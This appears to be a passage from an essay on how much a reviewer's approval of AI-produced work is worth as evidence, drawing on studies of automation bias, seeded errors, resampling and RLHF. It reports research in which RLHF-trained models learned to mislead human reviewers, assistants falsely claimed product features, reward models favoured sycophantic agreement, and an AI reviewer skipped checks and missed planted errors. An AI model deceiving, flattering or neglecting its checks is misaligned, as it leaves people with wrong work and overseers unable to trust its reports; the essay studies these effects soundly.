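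*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI assistance, reports the same weakness in its own procedure, in which one AI system attacks the claims another produces. If both systems accept the same flawed lemma, the error passes unnoticed. A numerical check can also miss an error if it is run with only one set of random numbers. The paper treats a claim's survival under attack as evidence that the claim is correct, but not as proof.

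A reviewer's detection rate can also fall without any change in how he works. Suppose the next version of the software makes no slips but keeps the 40 wrong assumptions, so it gets 960 tables in 1,000 right. The only errors left are the kind the pharmacist catches 10 per cent of the time, so his ratio drops from 2.3 to about 1.06. His approval now adds almost nothing, raising the nurse's confidence in a table from 96 per cent to 96.2 per cent. She is still better off than before, because the software improved.

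*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models check one another's answers. Fifteen models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and the models then judged the answers without an answer key. When the answering model was more capable, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of its correct ones. On harder problems, the checkers rejected more correct answers but showed no consistent change in how many wrong ones they caught.

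The drop can be large. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker working without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Even if it had approved every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of its approval would have fallen from about 3.1 to 1.2. These checkers were AI models, so how often people catch an AI's errors has to be measured separately. But a hospital that measured its pharmacist's detection rate on last year's software shouldn't assume that the figure still holds.

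### Repeated submission

Suppose each pharmacist on a ward catches 80 per cent of wrong tables, whatever the error, and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones. A pharmacist is then 4.75 times as likely to sign off a correct table as a wrong one (0.95 ÷ 0.2), so one sign-off raises the nurse's confidence that a table is correct from 90 per cent to about 97.7 per cent.

Now suppose a technician whose table is rejected can resubmit it unchanged, up to five submissions in total, and that each review independently has the same 80 per cent chance of catching an error. A wrong table fails all five reviews with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so it passes with a probability of about 67 per cent. A correct table is almost certain to pass. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the nurse should be only 93 per cent confident. Each review is as careful as before and the initials look the same, so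 she can't work out how much they should raise her confidence unless she knows how many attempts the technician was allowed.

Independence between reviews makes agreement more valuable when every reviewer must approve, but it does harm here because one approval is enough. If a pharmacist who spots an error once would spot it every time, the technician gains nothing by sending the table back unchanged, and the ratio stays at 4.75. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models AI systems that produce many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. The model allows for both independent and repeated verdicts. Each answer has its own tendency to be accepted, and at one extreme every repeated check gives the same verdict as the first. Iyengar's data on AI judges show a good deal of this repetition. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least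 six of eight judges.

With AI, a technician may not bother to resubmit the old table, since the software can write a new one in seconds. For a single task, Iyengar shows that this need not weaken the evidence. Let p be the chance that a draft is correct. Then

chance that an accepted draft is correct = p × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ [p × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − detection rate)]

If every new draft has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, an approved draft has a 97.7 per cent chance, no matter how many drafts the reviewer rejected before it.

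But p differs from one task to another. Iyengar gives the example of a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that attempted 128 mathematics problems and solved them 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer on 96 per cent of them. The real figure was 61 per cent, because there were 44 that the model almost never solved.

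Suppose that out of 1,000 dosing tables, the software always gets the 900 easy ones right and the 100 hard ones wrong, however many times it redrafts them. Of the tables approved on the first draft, 97.7 per cent are correct, compared with 73 per cent of those approved on the second and 14 per cent of those approved on the third. The percentage falls because nearly all the easy tables have been approved before the third round, which leaves mostly hard ones. A nurse who sees that a pharmacist approved the third draft should be worried, however good the pharmacist is, but a system that records only the final approval would not show her which draft it was.

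Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They drew 200 solutions per problem from various language models, accepted the first one that passed a short set of tests, and used a much longer set to identify the accepted programs that were wrong. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and so were more likely to end in a wrong program that passed. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing time was free, and it could be zero for weak models with heavily penalized errors.

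### Training on human approval

Developers can also use people's judgements to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the judgements are approvals, the training favours whatever reviewers approve.

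An idealised case shows the effect on the evidence most clearly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a form of training that multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the 1,000 tables with slips and wrong assumptions are drafts of one table, the reward is the pharmacist's approval, and his verdict depends only on what is in the draft. Very strong training then removes the 103 drafts he would reject and leaves the 897 he would approve.

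The trained software is therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, up from 90. The pharmacist now approves everything it produces, so his ratio is 1. The nurse's table is as likely to be correct as an approved one was before, because the evidence his approval used to add is already in the software's record. If she knows the new record and also multiplies by the old ratio of 2.3, she counts his judgement twice and reaches 98 per cent instead of 95.

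In that case the training only selects among drafts that the software already produced. The result could be worse if the software learned to make new kinds of errors that reviewers approve. Approvals would then rise without a matching gain in correctness, and the rise would look like progress to anyone who couldn't check the work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The reviewers didn't know whether an output came from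 the model before or after training.

After the training, reviewers approved more outputs, although correctness barely changed. In question answering, approval of wrong outputs rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one built from general human preferences. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Even if reviewers had approved every correct program, a correct program would have been at most 3.4 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one before the training, and 2.1 times after it. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote.

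Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that it cut the training passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters can't read everything either.

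Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming task, affecting roughly a third of the problems, but did not retrain the model for that task. So the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these trained models still stands. It is good evidence about training on approvals from a judge who can't see the source. It is much weaker evidence about training with well-informed judges, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

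Later work suggests that the outcome depends on what the approvals reward. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained for immediate user satisfaction, with users who could see only a product's price. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one assistant claimed that the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before the training and 67.9 per cent after. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent, and its admissions that it didn't know fell from 62.3 to 9.7 per cent. A reviewer who uses such admissions to decide what to check would lose most of them.

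Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts they tested, agreement scored higher on average than correction. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The risk for a sign-off is greatest when the pharmacist includes a wrong assumption in his request. Software with this tendency would build the table on that assumption, and he is unlikely to catch the error because he already believes it.

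Studies of automatic checkers help to distinguish learning new errors from selecting old ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers made a checker reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training with that flawed checker reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Random mistakes by a checker mostly just slowed learning, because a model can't learn to trigger them.

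Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied test flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang trained small models on the same programming problems with either about three tests per problem or about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points with no matching gain on new problems. On those, the two versions of the main model ended within a quarter of a point of each other. Wrong programs that passed the weaker tests were present from the start of training and didn't become more common, which suggests that the tests were accepting errors the models already made rather than that the models learned to exploit the tests. Zhang trained for only 400 steps and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

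Liang and colleagues classified the assistants' claims with an AI judge, and Shapira and colleagues used reward models. Neither study measured how often human reviewers approve wrong work before and after training. Developers could also train a model to make its errors easier to find. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. Reviewers' approval would be stronger evidence if this helped them catch a larger share of errors, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

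## How often do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Calculating a pharmacist's detection rate requires knowing which of his tables were wrong, so most researchers insert the mistakes themselves. They show people a mixture of correct and wrong AI advice and record how people respond to each. The inserted mistakes are called seeded errors.

### Physicians with flawed advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alongside their usual reference sources. Qazi and colleagues gave half of the physicians the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, they put errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients (*Automation Bias in Large Language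 Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2026).

The errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them, according to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences). *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a different and fatal disease. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the information the physicians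 had.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group given advice containing errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues report a larger gap of 14.0 points as their main result, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

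The 11.6-point gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The 14.0-point gap comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups, which can easily arise by chance when each group has only 22 people. Because the gap grew after the adjustment, those differences had probably favoured the physicians with flawed advice and hidden part of the harm. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were accurate 90.5 per cent of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, and adjustment widened that gap too, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

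Even the adjusted gap understates the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because it averages over all six patients and the advice on three of them was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

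These scores can't be turned into a likelihood ratio, because a physician could accept the wrong diagnosis and still earn marks for sensible next steps, or reject it and lose marks elsewhere.

In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training averaged 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent with only conventional resources. The comparison across trials is rough, because the physicians were different and the cases may have been too. But it suggests that doctors given advice that was wrong half the time may still have done better than doctors with no AI. A hospital could be right to give its staff such a tool even if their agreement with any one suggestion was weak evidence that it was correct.

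The physicians in the earlier trial also failed to use some of the model's good advice. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, though physicians outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases, according to an article from the university, LUMS. A reviewer with this record would send back correct tables as well as wrong ones.

### Is this automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute Qazi and colleagues' conclusion. They attribute the lower scores to the ordinary effect of wrong information, not to automation bias.

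The trial's design can't rule this out. Its other registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes two groups, both with AI advice. Neither group worked unaided or received the same errors from a human colleague. To show that the AI made a difference, the researchers would have had to give some physicians the same flawed suggestions under a specialist's name. If those physicians had done just as badly, the objection would be right.

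In a later randomized study, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, since it suggests that the physicians in Pakistan might have trusted a colleague's errors just as readily. It doesn't show that physicians check either kind of advice well.

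The myasthenia case gives some support to both sides. A physician who believed the electromyogram had been done had a reason to suspect ALS, and was reasoning sensibly from a false report. But she also had the patient's description, and comparing it with the report would have shown that nobody had done the test. If she skipped the comparison because the software seemed reliable, that was automation bias, but she might also have skipped it for a colleague's note.

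The term comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people use automated aids in flying, and most later work on the subject goes back to theirs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes their conclusion that automated cues appear to make people less likely to seek out other information or to think through all the information they have. Because this conclusion compares how people behave with and without an aid, testing it requires an unaided group.

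Some medical studies also measure how accurate clinicians are without AI. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 clinicians from 13 American states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used improved their accuracy only slightly. So bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice, although bad advice from a colleague might do the same.

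An unaided group can also show how many of the AI's mistakes people would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested diagnoses while physicians were still talking to simulated patients. The system's wrong suggestions were its own errors. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 per cent. Physicians who didn't see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47, or 40 per cent. The difference could be due to chance. If these figures are typical, people who agree with a wrong AI would often have made the same mistake without it.

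The nurse with the dosing table doesn't need to settle the dispute. The likelihood ratio of the pharmacist's sign-off depends on how often he approves a wrong table, not on whether he does so because he trusts machines, because wrong figures mislead everyone, or because he would have made the same mistake. The objection matters if she wants to compare his sign-off on the software's table with one on a junior colleague's table. If Zwaan and colleagues are right, he may miss just as many errors in the colleague's table.

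### Experience and presentation

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to measuring error detection. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

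When the suggestion was correct, a radiologist who chose the right category was agreeing with it. When it was wrong, a radiologist who chose the wrong category had usually either copied it or picked another wrong category, and the review's figures don't separate the two. Assuming they all copied it gives the lowest likelihood ratio their agreement could have.

| Readers | Right category, correct suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion | Lowest likelihood ratio of agreement |
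|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

At worst, then, an inexperienced radiologist's agreement with the AI was no evidence that the AI was correct. The very experienced radiologists did much better, but they still chose a wrong category for more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong one.

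Experience helped in other studies too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave breast imaging residents a language model's estimates of cancer risk, some deliberately wrong. The residents recommended the right next step in 84.0 per cent of assessments with correct estimates and 67.3 per cent with wrong ones. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among early-stage residents but held steady among advanced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, found that experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible to wrong advice. It also cites studies in which people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, so their agreement was at least some evidence that a recommendation was correct.

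The same reviewer may catch more or fewer mistakes depending on what the software shows him. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnoses between 25 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the format of its output. Even if they had followed every correct diagnosis, their agreement would have had a likelihood ratio of 4 with the best format and 1.25 with the worst. A hospital that redesigns its dosing software could unintentionally change how strongly the pharmacist's initials indicate that a dose is correct.

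### Puzzles with a chatbot

In the largest of these studies, *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 ordinary people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle in that test has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

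In the first experiment described in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), each participant had seven puzzles to solve. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, with equal confidence. People working alone got about 46 per cent right. People with access to the chatbot got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and about 31 per cent when its answer was wrong.

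Those averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. They opened it on more than half, and Shaw told Dolan that they then followed its suggestion over 90 per cent of the time when it was correct and about 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Adopting an answer is the closest thing to approval in this experiment. If we take the first figure as 93 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 0.93 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.16. Even if people had followed every correct answer, it would have been only 1.25. If a pharmacist's initials had a ratio of 1.16, they would raise the nurse's confidence in a table from 90 per cent to about 91.

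Some accounts of the research report that people followed 73 per cent of wrong answers, not 80. The two figures are consistent if the lower one pools all three experiments, because one group in the third experiment followed wrong answers much less often. The choice between them matters little here, since even with 73 per cent the ratio could be at most 1.37.

People also chose when to consult the chatbot, perhaps mostly on puzzles they found hard. More than half of the answers people gave alone were wrong, so some of those who agreed with a wrong chatbot would probably have failed without it. As with the simulated consultations, this affects how many of the errors can be attributed to the chatbot, but not how much a third party can infer from a person's agreement with it.

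The second experiment tested time pressure. All 485 participants could use the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy overall. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the loss, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without the limit. So a pharmacist with more time wouldn't necessarily catch many more errors unless something also made him use the time to check.

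In the third experiment, with 450 participants, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. This half rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. If they still followed all of the correct advice, they were about 1.7 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, up from 1.25 times without the payment and feedback. That is an improvement, but they still followed most of the wrong advice, even though it cost them money.

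We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money, because Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together. The feedback may have mattered more, since it let people discover within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable. Pharmacists rarely get such quick feedback, and may not find out for weeks, if at all, that a dose was slightly too low.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out. A relying party therefore can't safely treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign of careful checking. If the pharmacist writes "certain" beside his initials, he may be confident because he used the software.

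People who enjoy working through problems, and those who scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), rejected more of the wrong answers. People with more trust in AI accepted more of them. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they think it may be rational when the AI is more accurate than the person on a well-defined task.

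### Experts who were asked to check

The physicians and puzzle-solvers judged the AI's answer only as a step toward finding an answer. A reviewer's main task is to judge, and *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people on that task.

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score and the reasons for it, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but did not reveal that they had changed some of the scores by at least two points. After discarding unsuitable changes, the researchers had 26 seeded errors.

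Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert's agreement rating was 1 or 2. By this measure, the experts caught 44 per cent of the seeded errors but also gave a 1 or 2 to 10 per cent of the correct scores. The likelihood ratio of an expert's approval is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.6. A sign-off of this quality would raise the nurse's confidence in a table from 90 per cent to about 93.5 per cent.

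Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29 per cent of the scores that were off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four, the largest error possible on a five-point scale. Assuming the same false-alarm rate throughout, they were about 1.3, 1.5 and 2 times as likely to approve a correct score as one with an error of each size. They were somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent).

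These rates depend on which ratings the researchers counted as catching an error. They counted an expert who rated a seeded error 3, the middle of the scale, as having missed it, though he may have had doubts. Using the whole scale, Dong and colleagues calculated that a seeded error would receive lower agreement than a correct score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The experts could tell good scores from bad ones fairly well, and yes-or-no answers would have hidden some of that ability. If the pharmacist recorded how strongly he agreed with each dose, the nurse could learn more than she can from his initials.

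Dong and colleagues also found that noticing an error often didn't lead to a revision. The experts changed their own scores 21 per cent of the time when the AI's score contained a seeded error, and 17 per cent of the time when it was correct. Keeping a score could be the right response, as when an expert had given a video 4, saw the AI give it 1, and disagreed. When experts did change a score after seeing a seeded error, they moved it towards the error and away from the reference score only 17 per cent of the time.

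In many workplaces, though, the reviewer has no score of his own to keep. The AI's draft goes out unless he changes it, so if he notices a problem and changes nothing, he has approved the error. EduPanel's two rounds separated noticing a problem from acting on it. A hospital that wants to know its pharmacist's detection rate should count the tables he sends back, rather than the doubts he mentions afterwards.

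One researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, which could have favoured the AI. But the 77 per cent figure hardly changed when Dong and colleagues set the correct scores in other ways, including from the experts' first-round ratings alone. A bigger problem is that judgements of teaching quality are partly subjective. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw any AI scores, so some apparent missed errors may be honest differences of opinion, which are less likely over the correct dose for a patient.

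### From experiments to sign-offs

Seeded errors can be easier or harder to find than an AI's own errors. Dong and colleagues left out any error that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, though real work contains such errors. In a video on meiosis, a kind of cell division, the narration put DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. A detection rate measured on checkable errors will be too high for a reviewer who also faces errors he lacks the knowledge to recognise. On the other hand, Qazi and colleagues wrote errors to mislead physicians, and an invented electromyogram may be more persuasive than a dosing program's average mistake.

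Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Three of the six suggestions were wrong for the physicians given flawed advice, as were about half of the chatbot's answers and 12 of the 40 later suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists. This may have raised the detection rates, because people who keep meeting errors have a reason to stay alert. A pharmacist whose software gets 99 tables in 100 right may put less effort into checking the next one. If so, he would catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

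Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, may underestimate how often professionals catch an AI's mistakes, because the participants had no professional training in the task and little to lose. A pharmacist knows the drugs, answers for his decisions and may remember patients who came to harm. The results for experienced radiologists suggest that such knowledge can make a real difference, though nobody in these experiments was treating a patient.

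Some evidence comes from ordinary practice, where clinicians dealt with real errors and patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the patient received unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians therefore caught 75 per cent of the errors, a much higher rate than the experts achieved with EduPanel. If they also accepted every correct reading, the ratio of their acceptance rates for correct and wrong readings would be 4. But a doctor reading an electrocardiogram can see the tracing and is looking for a familiar mistake. The pharmacist has to find an unknown kind of error in a table with dozens of cells, and can check the table only by working out the doses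 or finding a reliable source for them.

The Pakistani trial used ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The AI checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested caught a smaller share of errors when the model that made them was more capable. If the same is true of people, they catch a smaller share of current models' errors than these experiments found.

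## Why do people check less as they trust the AI more?

Whether a pharmacist catches a software error depends partly on how long he looks. He decides how long to look based partly on how often he thinks the software is wrong, so he has less reason to start looking if he expects to find nothing.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

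chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss if it gets through > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a short financial brief. A full check takes 27 minutes and finds any error, while a wrong figure that gets through takes 600 minutes to correct. Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs (27 ÷ 600) are wrong. If one brief in ten is wrong, 27 minutes of checking saves an average of 60 minutes of correction. At one in a hundred, it saves only 6, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total time should sign without looking.

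A weaker check has a higher break-even rate. For someone who would find only half of the errors, checking isn't worthwhile until 9 per cent of briefs are wrong, so the people who are worst at finding errors have the most reason not to check.

Most reviewers can also look for a while and then stop. Lijo models this with a rule from the theory of search. If there is an error, it takes five minutes to find on average, and each further minute has the same chance of exposing an error that is still hidden. Repairing the error takes 10 minutes and avoids the 600-minute loss, so finding it saves 590 minutes. The reviewer should keep looking until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 per cent, because after that another minute of looking saves less than a minute on average.

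If the reviewer never rejects correct work, the model also gives the value of his sign-off on a draft he approves unchanged:

| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking | Errors caught | Likelihood ratio | Confidence before and after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 35 | 70% → 98.8% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 12 | 90% → 99.1% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 2.4 | 98% → 99.1% |
| 0.85% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 99.15% → 99.15% |

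As the AI improves, a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased checks less. His approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is correct, but the relying party still ends up about 99 per cent confident each time. The sign-off only raises confidence from the AI's own reliability to the level at which more checking isn't worth the effort. Once the AI reaches that level without him, his sign-off adds nothing.

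### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

This reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Lijo also tested a reviewer who trusted the AI too much, but the reviewers in the test were AI models, so it is not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company accounts, and some of the briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and it was told to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600.

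Twelve of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, 30 per cent, it checked every draft and missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing for 29 of the same drafts and missed 9 of the 12 errors. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The over-trusting reviewer was at most 1.3 times as likely to approve a correct draft as a wrong one.

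Warning the reviewers hardly helped. Lijo gave some of them the 3 per cent figure and told them to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

In a separate set of reviews, Lijo varied the error rate and told the reviewer the true rate each time. The reviewer looked up either none of the lines or all nine in 96 per cent of these reviews, whereas the search model predicts a gradual reduction in checking. It switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent, close to the break-even rate. A reviewer that behaves like this can stop checking altogether after a small change in its estimate of the AI's error rate.

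### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) modelled a similar choice and then ran an experiment with professional recruiters. In the model, an AI gives each job candidate a score, from which the recruiter works out the probability that the candidate is good. He can rely on the score, or make an effort and learn the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to him, and making the effort subtracts C from that, where C is less than one half. He makes the effort only when the probability is between C and 1 − C, because only then does the score leave him with enough doubt.

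A more precise AI gives better advice but leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. Suppose half of all candidates are good and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter doesn't check | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

Final decisions are worst with the middle AI. The recruiter still prefers it to the weakest one because he values the effort he saves more than he minds the extra mistakes. The result depends on the generous assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right.

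Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematical ability. The résumés came from data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or nearly all of the time, told them how accurate their AI was, and paid a bonus for accurate judgements. The results exclude each recruiter's first 12 résumés, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

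| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1–10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

(Except for the rates of following the AI, the figures for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's adjusted estimates to the average for the group without AI.)

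Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85 per cent AI were less accurate than those with the 75 per cent AI. The evidence is weak for the decisions themselves, where the gap is one percentage point and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). It is somewhat stronger for the 1–10 score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment). The difference in time spent is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in clicks, which show how much of each résumé the recruiters opened, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

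The recruiters with the 85 per cent AI also spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. So the good AI didn't clearly reduce recruiters' effort, but the mediocre one made them spend about 50 per cent longer on each résumé.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how strongly a recruiter's agreement indicated that the AI was right. Each decision was yes or no, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation was right. By this estimate, recruiters using the AI that was 85 per cent accurate followed about 78 per cent of its correct recommendations and 48 per cent of its wrong ones, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to follow a correct one (the likelihood ratio). For the AI that was 75 per cent accurate, the figures are 69 and 5 per cent, a ratio above 10. Small errors in the averages would change the second ratio a lot, and 5 per cent looks too low for people who were wrong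 more than a quarter of the time on their own. But agreement was probably much better evidence of a correct recommendation when the AI was less accurate.

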